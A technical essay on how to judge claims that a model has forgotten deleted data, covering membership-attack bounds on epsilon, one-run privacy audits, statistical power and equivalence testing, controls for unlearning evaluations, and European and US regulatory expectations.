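| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

### From error rates to ε

The limits in the table follow directly from the definition. Let S be the set of models for which the attack flags the record. The first probability is then the attack's TPR and the second is its FPR, so

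TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the models for which the attack does not flag the record gives a second condition:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

Solving both for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR))

and the auditor uses the larger of the two values. For RULI's rates, with δ at 0.00001, the first is ln(22.75), or about 3.1, and the second is only 0.25. The point estimate of ε is therefore 3.1.

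Sampling error lowers the ε an auditor can defend. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which replaces each measured error rate with the upper limit of an exact interval. Each limit has 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. If RULI's rates came from 400 images in each group, with 91 deleted images and 4 held-out ones flagged, the TPR could be as low as 18.7% and the FPR as high as 2.5%. The data would then support only an ε of about 2.0.

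Even a perfect attack can support only a limited lower bound on ε. If the company's attack flagged all 1,000 deleted messages and none of the 1,000 held-out ones, either true error rate could still be as high as 0.37%. The lower bound would be ln(0.9963 / 0.0037), or about 5.6. *UniAud* (2025) describes the same limit, which depends on the number of observations. To support a lower bound of 8, the company would need about 11,000 messages in each group and no errors.

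These figures also depend on which models the auditor compares. A membership attack on an unlearned model compares records it was trained on and then unlearned with records that were never in its training data, without using a retrained model. If unlearning always produces a model within ε of the retrained one, two unlearned models with the same retain set can be up to 2ε apart. Ignoring δ, a gap of 3.1 in a membership attack therefore shows only that ε for unlearning is at least about 1.6. To estimate that ε directly, the auditor has to attack retrained models as well.

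### When the rates are pooled over records

The TPR and FPR in the definition are rates over many training runs for one fixed record, as Aerni and colleagues stress. RULI's rates and the company's are averages over many records. Averages can still give a valid lower bound on ε, because if every record satisfies TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, the averages satisfy it too. A pooled estimate of 3.1 therefore means that ε is at least 3.1 for the most exposed record, apart from sampling error. Both rates must be averaged over the same records, which a tester can arrange by choosing at random which records go into training.

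The pooled ε can be far too low for an exposed record. In the earlier example with ten fully exposed messages among 1,000, the TPR was 1.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, so the pooled ε is 2.4. With one exposed message among 1,000 it is 0.7, and with one in a million it is 0.001. For the exposed messages, no finite ε is large enough. A company therefore shouldn't describe a pooled ε as the risk to each customer.

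### Why a failed attack gives no upper bound

Suppose the company's attack flags 10 of the 1,000 deleted messages and 10 of the 1,000 held-out ones. The point estimate of ε is ln(1) = 0, and the lower bound is also 0. A lower bound of 0 is correct for every procedure, including one that leaves all 1,000 messages in the model. The company can use the same counts to put an upper limit on this attack's TPR, but not on the TPR of other attacks.

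A proof gives an upper bound on ε and an attack gives a lower one, and audits of procedures with proven guarantees show that the two can be far apart. Dorseuil and colleagues reran a 2020 audit by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea on a small image classifier whose training had a proven upper bound of 8. The attack gave a lower bound of only 0.94, so the true value could have been anywhere from 0.94 to 8. The company has no proof for its unlearning method, so it has no upper bound.

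A stronger attack can raise the lower bound without any change to the model. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that stronger attacks on image classifiers raised the bound by a factor of up to three. An auditor who had taken the earlier bound as an estimate of the leakage would have underestimated it by at least the same factor.

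### From hundreds of training runs to one

Early audits, around 2018, looked for bugs in software for private data analysis. Jagielski and colleagues applied the approach to machine learning by planting a record designed to be easy to detect and training many models with and without it. This measures the two rates exactly as the definition requires but takes hundreds or thousands of training runs.

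In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got much tighter bounds by letting the auditor see every intermediate step of training and by assuming a shape for the ROC curve. The training method they audited, *DP-SGD*, adds normally distributed noise at each step, so they treated the attack as a choice between two normal distributions with equal spread. The distance between these is the d′ of signal detection theory, which privacy researchers call μ. RULI's rates correspond to a μ of 1.58, which converts to an ε of about 7.5 when δ is 0.00001, instead of 3.1. But this conversion is valid only if the whole curve has the assumed shape. The company can't assume that shape, because most unlearning methods add no such noise.

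Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number of runs to one:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in training.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Score every canary. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
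4. Count the correct guesses and find the largest ε that would make so many correct guesses unlikely.

If δ is 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), regardless of any information from the other canaries. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right. The point estimate of ε is ln(90/10), or 2.2, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 1.6. The proof does not require the scores to be independent, so it applies even though all the canaries share one model.

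With 5,000 canaries and access to every training step, Steinke and colleagues found lower bounds on leakage of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for classifiers with proven upper bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The lower bounds were much weaker when they could see only the final model, and weaker still when they added ordinary training data. They could not tell whether the attacks were poor or the final model leaked less than the proof allows.

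Many of these published bounds are too high for their stated confidence. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses on the same scores and reported the best result, acknowledging that this reduces the confidence. Nasr and colleagues chose their threshold in the same way. In simulations by Dorseuil and colleagues, bounds chosen this way exceeded the true value up to 19.4% of the time, but at 95% confidence this should happen at most 5% of the time. The table shows their recalculations for a proven ε of 8.

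| Audit | Training runs | What the auditor sees | Bound by the original method | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues (2020) | Many | Final model | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | Many | Every step | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke and colleagues | One | Every step | 3.57 | 3.1 |

The table doesn't rank the methods, because the audits used different models and data, and the first used 99% confidence. Jagielski and colleagues chose their threshold on separate scores, so their original bound was valid. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest splitting the scores into five parts by default. The auditor chooses a threshold on one part, computes the bound from the other four, and repeats this for each part. If each of the five bounds has a 1% error allowance, the auditor can report the largest at 95% confidence.

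### What one run can miss

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that no attack, however good, can make one-run audits accurate for every procedure. They illustrate the three reasons with procedures that have an infinite ε:

- One procedure publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor knows everything about that record and nothing about the others, so nearly all guesses are blind.
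- Another publishes the whole dataset, but only rarely. A single run will probably miss it.
- A third takes a dataset of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the last, but the auditor, who knows none of the random choices, learns nothing useful.

Keinan and colleagues describe a one-run audit as measuring protection for the average record, in a typical output, against an attacker with partial knowledge. Differential privacy covers the worst case of all three. The difference between the average and the worst-case record matters most for the company, because a model that exposes a single message could pass the audit.

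Newer methods give bounds closer to the true leakage when the procedure allows it. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report tight results for several differentially private procedures. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, argue that turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. They instead add up the signals from all the canaries and use the sum's approximately normal distribution to get tighter bounds from one run of DP-SGD. Their auditor needs access to the training steps.

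The company can't run a one-run audit on its released model, because customers chose the deletions and the training messages weren't selected at random. It can audit a practice run instead, by including a random half of the canaries in training and then unlearning that half. The resulting ε applies to training and unlearning combined.

An outside tester can't randomize which records a model trains on. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) propose a method that uses only known training records and known held-out records. They warn that without a correction, differences in date or vocabulary between the two groups can be counted as leakage. To correct for this, they use each record's content to estimate how likely it is to be a training record, and discount the attack's guesses accordingly. The bound becomes weak when the two groups hardly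 overlap in content.

### How the NeurIPS competition measured forgetting

The organisers of the 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, estimated ε separately for each deleted record. For the competition, which drew 1,121 teams, they trained a classifier to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces. Entrants submitted code to make the classifier forget roughly 2% of its training data, without access to the photographs or the classifier. The code had to run in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. Each person's photographs were either all in the forget set or all in the retain set.

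Triantafillou and colleagues, who ran it, scored each entry as follows:

1. Run the entry 512 times with different random seeds, and compare the results with 512 models retrained without the forget set.
2. For each deleted photograph, record the probability that each model gives to the correct age group, on the same rescaled axis that LiRA uses.
3. Try many rules for telling the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Some rules use one threshold, and others flag values between two thresholds.
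4. Convert each rule's error rates into ε and keep the largest value for that photograph.
5. Award points for each photograph, halving them for every increase of 0.5 in ε, and average over the forget set.
6. Multiply the average by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to retraining, on both the retain set and new photographs.

This tests the retraining claim, since the attacker must distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. With 512 models of each kind, the largest finite estimate is ln(511), or about 6.2. The estimates are not confidence bounds, because the organisers chose the best rule and measured its success on the same models. When they repeated the analysis with separate models for the two steps, the entries scored slightly better but their ranking did not change.

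Several of the leading entries beat established methods such as SCRUB on this measure, but they had an advantage because they were developed to do well on it. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the network's weights before training it further on the retain set, and lost more accuracy than any other entry. Methods whose forget-set accuracy was about equally close to a retrained model's often had very different forgetting scores, so accuracy was a poor substitute for the full test.

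The results for individual photographs are more worrying. Some photographs had an estimated ε close to the maximum under all twelve methods the organisers compared, so a high average score did not mean that a method protected everyone in the forget set. The photographs that were hardest to forget often differed between the two methods with the best forgetting scores. The organisers considered scoring each method by its worst photograph, but they thought this measure too pessimistic, and many methods scored alike on it.

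The test also takes a lot of compute. Its most careful form, with 20 repetitions of 1,024 models, requires 20,480 retrained models and as many original ones. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that unlearning loses its purpose if checking it takes more compute than retraining. A company could reduce the compute per deletion by testing a method once and then using it for many deletions, but it would need good evidence that the method works equally well on new forget sets.

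### Methods that do give an upper bound

An upper bound on ε has to come from a proof about the procedure. One option is to train with differential privacy from the start. DP-SGD limits how far any single record can move the parameters in each step, then adds enough random noise to hide that record's effect. If the company had fine-tuned this way with an ε of 1 for each message, the limits in the first table would apply to what any attacker could learn about one message, even if the company never unlearned it.

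The guarantee is weaker for groups of records. Removing k records one at a time can multiply a probability by e^ε at each step, so the guarantee for the group is kε, with a larger δ. If ε is 1 for each message, a customer who wrote 20 messages would have an ε of 20, and the whole forget set of 1,000 would have an ε of 1,000, which is no protection. The company could instead treat all of a customer's messages as one record, but this usually takes more noise for the same ε.

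The noise also lowers accuracy. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues reached 76% on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8, which they described as comparable to the state of the art, while the ordinary classifiers that Jebreel and colleagues attacked reached about 94%. An ε of 8 on its own still permits an almost perfect attack. Aerni and colleagues used less noise and kept accuracy at 88% or more. This made their proven guarantee meaningless, but their attacks found less leakage than in any of the five other defences they tested. Noise can reduce leakage even when the proven guarantee is meaningless, but the only evidence of the reduction then comes from attacks.

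Sharded training, which splits the data among separate models and retrains only the affected ones, gives the strongest possible unlearning guarantee, with ε and δ both 0. The company doesn't need an attack to establish this, but it does need to show that it followed the procedure. Sharding can lower accuracy, and it saves little retraining when deletions affect all the models.

*Certified removal* updates the existing model and comes with a proof that the result is close to a retrained one. The proofs work best for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point. Retraining would always lead to that point, so researchers can bound how far from it a short update ends up and add enough noise to hide the remaining distance. A neural network's loss has no single lowest point. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) say in *Attribute-to-Delete* that the methods with guarantees for large neural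 networks tend to reduce accuracy considerably, require major changes to training, or both.

A proof also covers only the procedure it describes. Dorseuil and colleagues list wrongly calibrated noise and faulty sampling among the errors that have invalidated privacy guarantees in practice. If an attack yields a valid lower bound on ε that exceeds the promised value, that is strong evidence of such an error.

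These guarantees are not widely used for today's large models. Cebere and colleagues attribute the limited use of differential privacy in large-scale training to lost performance and the cost of rebuilding existing data systems. The company is in a better position because it only fine-tunes. It can add noise only during fine-tuning, which Aerni and colleagues say gives a better balance of privacy and accuracy when the base model comes from public data. It can also retrain exactly from the base model, if it can afford to repeat the fine-tuning for each batch of deletions. Neither option protects a customer whose message was already in the base model's training text.

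## Working out what a failed attack supports

A successful attack shows that a model leaks training data. A failed attack does not put an upper limit on how much the model leaks, but it can still be evidence of forgetting. This evidence is stronger the more likely the attack was to succeed if the model had retained the training data. Statisticians call that probability the test's *power*.

### The weight of a failed attack

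The company first needs a rule for deciding whether the attack has succeeded, such as "report retention if the AUC is above 0.53". The rule's power is the chance of reporting retention when the model retains a stated number of messages. Its *false-alarm rate* is the chance of reporting retention when the model has forgotten all the messages. This rate applies to the test as a whole, unlike the FPR, which applies to individual records.

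The attack fails with probability 1 − power if the model retains the messages, and with probability 1 − false-alarm rate if it has forgotten them. The ratio of the two gives the weight of the failure:

likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

odds of retention after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% and retention and forgetting were equally likely before the test. With 10% power, the likelihood ratio for a failed attack is 0.90 / 0.99, or 0.91, so the failure lowers the probability of retention only from 50% to about 48%. With 95% power, the ratio is 0.05 and the probability falls to about 5%.

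| Power | Likelihood ratio | Probability of retention, from 50% before | Probability of retention, from 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 48% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% | 82% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1% | 8% |

A near-chance score provides almost no evidence of forgetting when the attack's power is close to its false-alarm rate, because the attack would probably have failed whether or not the model had forgotten the data.

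Doctors face the same problem when a test comes back negative. Browner and Newman (1987), in *Are All Significant P Values Created Equal?*, compare a study's power to a diagnostic test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects. In their example, a needle biopsy detects 80% of breast cancers and gives a negative result for 95% of women without cancer. They estimate that a 60-year-old woman with a firm lump has about a 50% chance of cancer, and warn that a negative biopsy would not rule it out. By the formula above, which *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls the negative likelihood ratio, her chance of cancer after a negative biopsy would still be 17%.

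The starting probability is a matter of judgement. Mayo and Morey object to judging statistical tests by such base rates, which they consider irrelevant to the evidence (*A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, 2017). The likelihood ratio doesn't use a base rate, so the company can report the ratio and let readers apply their own starting probability.

The power also depends on how much the model retains. With 1,000 messages in each group, the AUC has a standard error of 0.013, so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a cutoff of 0.530. If ten messages are fully exposed and the rest are at chance, the true AUC is 0.505, and the measured AUC exceeds the cutoff only about 3% of the time. A failed attack then lowers the probability of such a leak from 50% to 49.6%. With 100 fully exposed messages, the power is about 94%, so a failed attack would be strong evidence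 against a leak of that size.

A test at a low FPR has much more power to detect the ten messages. Suppose the company sets a threshold with a true FPR of 0.1%, so chance alone flags about one message in each group. The company reports retention if the attack flags at least four more deleted messages than held-out ones. Chance would produce such an excess less than 1% of the time, but ten fully exposed messages would produce it more than 99.9% of the time. A failed attack would lower the probability of the leak from 50% to less than 0.1%.

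### Trials that could not have found a difference

Medical researchers have often treated a weak test's failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. It included 100 patients, although a reported calculation suggested that it needed 1,800. If the treatments differed by an amount worth knowing about, the trial had only a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It found no significant difference, and its authors concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

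The trial had a 5% chance of finding a difference if one existed and, at the usual 5% significance level, the same chance if there was none. A negative result was therefore 95% likely in either case. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so the result should not have changed anyone's mind.

Several failed attacks with low power may miss a leak that the company would find by pooling the flags from many practice runs. Trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots had a similar problem. Only five of 24 trials found a significant reduction in deaths after heart attacks, but when researchers combined them, they found a reduction of 22%. Altman and Bland say the many non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value.

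### Equivalence tests and the 0.45 to 0.55 band

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. In an *equivalence test*, they assume instead that the difference is large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends this second kind of test to researchers who want to support a claim that there is no meaningful effect.

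Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain the common version of an equivalence test, which uses two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses a lower and an upper bound for differences too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference below the lower bound and one above the upper bound. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds. In one of their examples, two small groups had no significant difference in heart rate (p = 0.28), but the result was inconclusive because the data could not rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute.

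Gulati and Wunder accept an AUC from 0.45 to 0.55 as chance, which they acknowledge is not an equivalence test. With their 200 deleted texts and 300 others, the standard error is about 0.026, so the 90% interval extends 0.043 on either side of the measured AUC. An equivalence test with the same bounds would therefore accept only measured values from about 0.493 to 0.507.

The upper edge of their range is also too high to protect individual records. If 20 of the 200 deleted texts are fully exposed and the rest are at chance, the true AUC is 0.55. The measured AUC will fall within the range about half the time, compared with 94% for a model that has forgotten everything. If these two cases start out equally likely, a pass lowers the probability of the leak only from 50% to about 35%.

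Gulati and Wunder require all three of their runs to pass, though they say that three runs are still too few to show statistical equivalence. If the runs were independent, a leak of this size would pass the membership check in all three about one time in eight.

An equivalence test does not help if the bounds are too wide. The company's AUC of 0.500 has a 90% interval from 0.479 to 0.521, so it passes with bounds of 0.45 and 0.55. But the true AUC would be 0.521, still within those bounds, if 42 of the 1,000 deleted messages were fully exposed. Tomek and colleagues say that researchers should base the bounds on the smallest difference that matters and justify their choice. If the company can accept at most five fully exposed messages, the upper bound is 0.5025. A measured AUC of 0.500 can't pass that test with only 1,000 deleted messages, however many held-out messages the company adds.

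The company should instead test the difference between the TPR and FPR at a strict threshold. Suppose the attack flags 10 of 1,000 deleted messages and 10 of 1,000 held-out ones. The 90% interval for the difference extends about 0.7 percentage points either side of zero, which rules out more than about eight fully exposed messages. This test also avoids a problem with the AUC, where remembered and over-forgotten messages can cancel out.

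### Severity: whether the test could have found the fault

The statistician Jerzy Neyman called it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it. He wanted to know the test's power first, and gave 95% as an example of a high enough value. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) develops this idea into a requirement called *severity*. Data are good evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed with it less well if the claim were false.

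Power depends only on the cutoff, so it is the same whether a result falls just below the cutoff or far below it. Severity uses the result itself. In one example from Mayo and Spanos, a test concludes that a mean is above 12 if the sample average exceeds 12.4. If the average is 12.3, the claim that the true mean is at most 12.1 has a severity of only 16%, because a true mean of 12.1 would produce an average of 12.3 or lower 84% of the time.

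For the company, the severity of a claim such as "fewer than 50 messages are exposed" is the probability that the AUC would have been higher than the measured value if exactly 50 messages were exposed. The table assumes that the exposed messages are fully exposed and the others are at chance. Both measured AUCs are below the 0.530 cutoff, so both attacks count as failed.

| Claim | Power if the claim is just false | Severity if the measured AUC is 0.500 | Severity if the measured AUC is 0.520 |
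|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 exposed | 3% | 65% | 12% |
| Fewer than 50 exposed | 35% | 97% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 exposed | 94% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A severity of 97% describes how well the test has probed the claim, not the probability that the claim is true. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* criticizes the measure, arguing that a fixed standard such as 95% does not lead to a settled answer as samples grow and that the standard has to rise with the sample size.

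The calculation also depends on its assumptions. A measured AUC of 0.45 would give every claim in the table a higher severity than 0.500 does. But 0.45 is almost four standard errors below chance, which suggests over-forgetting or badly matched comparison records. The company would have to explain the low score before using it as evidence that few messages are exposed.

### Controls and the detection limit

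The power calculations so far have assumed that the attack scores every exposed message higher than any held-out one. Only an experiment can show whether it does. Mandal and Gottwald's attack on celebrity photographs did no better than chance even before unlearning, so a larger sample would have measured its AUC more precisely but would not have made the result better evidence of forgetting.

In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) checked their test set-up before interpreting results from models that answer questions about images. Before unlearning, the original model had to score at least 15 percentage points higher on the forget-set questions than a model trained without them. The gap on MLLMU-Bench was 12.7 points. They excluded that benchmark because differences between unlearning methods within that range would have been about as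 large as the sampling error.

They also reintroduced two coding mistakes. With the correct code, training raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points more than on other questions. The first mistake, stopping after one epoch, reduced this to 2 points. The second, computing the loss on the question and image as well as the answer, removed the gain entirely. Both faulty runs finished without an error message, so a tester who unlearned either model and then attacked it could have concluded that unlearning had worked when the training had failed.

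Testers can also check an attack by running it on a model retrained without the benchmark questions. For one combination of model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues' membership attack had an advantage of 0.01 on the original model and 0.19 on the retrained one, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tester who took a lower advantage as evidence of forgetting would have concluded that the model trained on the questions remembered less of them than the model that had never seen them.

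The company can use controls as follows:

1. Attack the original model before unlearning, and continue only if the attack succeeds.
2. Attack several models retrained without the forget set. The share of them for which the test reports retention is an estimate of the false-alarm rate.
3. In practice runs, unlearn all but a known number of the deleted messages, such as 10, 20 or 50 chosen at random. These are *positive controls*, because the model has trained on them and nobody has tried to remove them. Repeat the test with canaries that the company knows the model has memorized.
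4. Find the smallest number of retained messages that the test detects in at least 95% of runs. This is the test's *detection limit*. If the test succeeds in all of 59 independent runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that its power is at least 95%.
5. Test the released model with the same settings, and report the detection limit with the result.

Suppose there are n messages in each group, and the attack flags a share q of the positive controls. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 95%, the limit is approximately

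detection limit = 4 × √(2 × n × FPR) / (q − FPR)

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference in flag counts when the model has forgotten everything. The 4 is the rounded sum of 2.33, which keeps false alarms at 1%, and 1.64, which gives 95% power. With 1,000 messages in each group and an FPR of 1%, the limit is about 18 messages if the attack flags every control, 30 if it flags 60% of them and 200 if it flags 10%. For the AUC test, the limit is about 100 messages even if all of them are fully exposed.

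If the attack flags 60% of the controls and the test on the released model finds nothing, the company could write, "Our test had a 95% chance of detecting 30 or more messages retained as strongly as our controls, and it detected no leak." That result would not rule out a smaller leak.

The controls also have to resemble the failures the company is worried about. A message that nobody tried to unlearn is probably easier to detect than one that unlearning partly removed, and a canary may be easier still. The company should therefore include practice models whose unlearning it stopped early, and report separate detection limits for ordinary messages and canaries.

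### Leaking messages that the company doesn't test

In the earlier example, the company used 750 deleted messages to develop its attack and kept 250 for the test. Suppose five of the 1,000 messages leak. The chance that all five are among the 750 is

(750/1000) × (749/999) × (748/998) × (747/997) × (746/996) ≈ 24%

Even an attack that detects every leaking message it tests would miss the leak about a quarter of the time. If it detects only 60% of the leaking messages it tests, each of the five leaking messages has an 85% chance of going undetected, and the attack misses all five about 44% of the time.

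If a perfect attack finds nothing among the 250 messages, up to ten of the 1,000 could still be leaking at 95% confidence. Finding nothing in a larger sample would be stronger evidence that no messages leak. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where finding no reported cases is more convincing when 99% of a city's population has answered than when only 10% has. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of five leaking messages, the company would have to test 450 messages, or 950 if only one message leaks.

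The company can avoid the problem by dividing the messages into four parts. It develops the attack on three parts, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until it has tested the attack on every part. It then has to set the false-alarm rate for the four tests together.

### Tests that add information to the model

Controls are also necessary when an attack succeeds. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that tests meant to recover forgotten knowledge can teach the model the answers. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning the model on just five examples from the retain set brought its accuracy back up to 62.4%, which looks like strong evidence that it had kept the knowledge.

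Feng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can raise accuracy when there is nothing to recover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved significantly on questions from the collection that it had never seen, probably because the questions share patterns that help a model guess. Relearning tests on TOFU can therefore give false alarms. The recovery of biology knowledge was measured on a different benchmark, so this experiment does not show that it was a false alarm too.

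A prompt can also add information. Łucki and colleagues used an automatically optimized 100-token prompt to recover about 55% accuracy on nearly 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that a prompt of that length can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers would take about 1,430. But this capacity doesn't show that the prompt contained the answers, and Łucki and colleagues optimized it on fewer than ten questions.

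In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and optimized a prompt on that copy. The prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this gain as knowledge added by the prompt, though the prompt may also have helped the model use what it already knew.

The question format also affects the score. With an optimized prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. A tester who used only one format could wrongly conclude that a model had forgotten the data, or that it had retained it.

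Added information raises a test's false-alarm rate, and an unsuitable format can lower its power. The company can check for both by giving the original, unlearned and retrained models the same extra training or prompt, in several formats. The unlearned model's improvement is evidence of retention only if it is larger than the retrained model's. If the original model scores poorly in a format, the unlearned model's low score in that format is not evidence of forgetting. Feng and colleagues also recommend limiting how much information a tester may add and disclosing that limit.

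They tested only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, so their results show that these flaws exist but not how common they are. They treat memorized text that survives unlearning as strong evidence of failure, but a negative result on the same test as inconclusive. A measured detection limit would make the negative result more informative, at least for text the model retains as strongly as it retains the controls. Khan and colleagues, who cite these findings, still treat a low membership score as evidence only against the particular attack they ran.

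## A standard of evidence for forgetting claims, with a worked audit

European regulators expect companies to back up claims about personal data in trained models, and some of their guidance mentions membership attacks. But the regulators don't specify in it how badly an attack has to fail, so an auditor has to decide what evidence each claim needs.

### What regulators require

Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, entitles people to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. These include unlawful use of the data and withdrawn consent when the company has no other lawful basis, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. Gulati and Wunder point out that Article 17 does not define how to test a trained model for what remains of the data.

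The right covers a model only if the model itself contains personal data, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

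The opinion lists membership inference, reconstruction and the regurgitation of training data among the attacks to test. It warns that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It sets no numerical threshold, but says that merely asserting anonymity is not enough. Regulators should look for reports that state who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, and what the results were.

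The French regulator CNIL gives more practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It says most companies that train a model on personal data will need to attack it themselves. They should start with easy attacks, move on to harder ones, and recheck their conclusions as techniques improve. Fine-tuning on personal data is a warning sign, as are rare records, which models tend to memorize first. In one of CNIL's examples, a network that recognizes household appliances from energy use might be noticeably more confident about training households that own a rare appliance, and a membership attack could then reveal who took part. CNIL also uses the word "insignificant" without giving a number.

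A second guide, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), covers erasure requests. It calls retraining the most effective response and allows companies to handle several requests in one periodic retraining. Companies normally have a month to respond, and can take up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. There is no common test for the privacy of models yet, but CNIL's *PANAME* project, an 18-month partnership, aims to produce a software library that unifies how companies test it.

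The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made some companies destroy their models. Its 2021 *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, the company behind a photo app called Ever, gave the company 90 days to delete every model it had developed, even partly, with biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order requires no attack test, and unlearning would not satisfy it, because an unlearned model was still developed with the data.

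The JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal reports that one of the commissioners called this an "important course correction", because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep such algorithms. The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes another commissioner calling deletion one of "the more extreme measures". On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas that required no deletion.

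The Everalbum order prohibits the company from misrepresenting the extent to which it deletes personal information, so an exaggerated claim of forgetting could breach the order.

| Text | What the company has to show | Names membership attacks | Sets a numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 17 | Erasure without undue delay | No | No |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | For an anonymous model, an insignificant likelihood of obtaining any person's data | Yes | No |
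| CNIL guidance | The same, usually with attack results; for erasure, retraining or a proportionate alternative | Yes | No |
| FTC order against Everalbum | Destruction of the models, confirmed under oath | No | No |

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The next table gives the minimum evidence that would justify each wording of a forgetting claim. It synthesizes the evidence in the earlier sections and is not a published standard.

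| Wording | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "We acted on your request." | A deletion log and a measured change in the model's loss on the deleted records | Whether the model has forgotten them |
| "One attack did not separate the records on average." | An AUC with its confidence interval, matched held-out records, and proof that the attack works on the original model | A few exposed records; stronger attacks |
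| "This attack identifies at most a stated share of the deleted records." | Counts from a per-record attack at a threshold fixed in advance, with an upper confidence limit | Which records are exposed; other attacks |
| "No tested record was identifiable at 0.1% FPR by a per-record attack with this detection limit." | No flags, with the most exposed records among those tested, and positive controls | Leaks below the detection limit; other attacks |
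| "On these measures, the model behaves like a retrained one." | Several retrained models, which differ from the unlearned model no more than from one another | Other measures |
| "These methods did not recover the content." | Extraction, paraphrase, translation and relearning tests, with a retrained model for comparison | Other methods |
| "The procedure guarantees it." | Exact retraining or a proof that covers every forget set, and evidence that the company used the procedure on this model | Copies of the data in the retain set or the base model |

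Evidence for one wording does not necessarily support the wordings above it. For example, a company that has retrained exactly can cite the procedure as evidence, but a badly matched comparison may still produce an AUC far from 0.5.

The wording "no tested record was identifiable" suits a short list of targets better than a large forget set, where an attack is likely to flag at least one record by chance. For the whole forget set, an upper limit on the share of identifiable records is a more realistic claim.

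No attack can justify what the company told its customers, that the model no longer retains their messages. Exact retraining comes closest.

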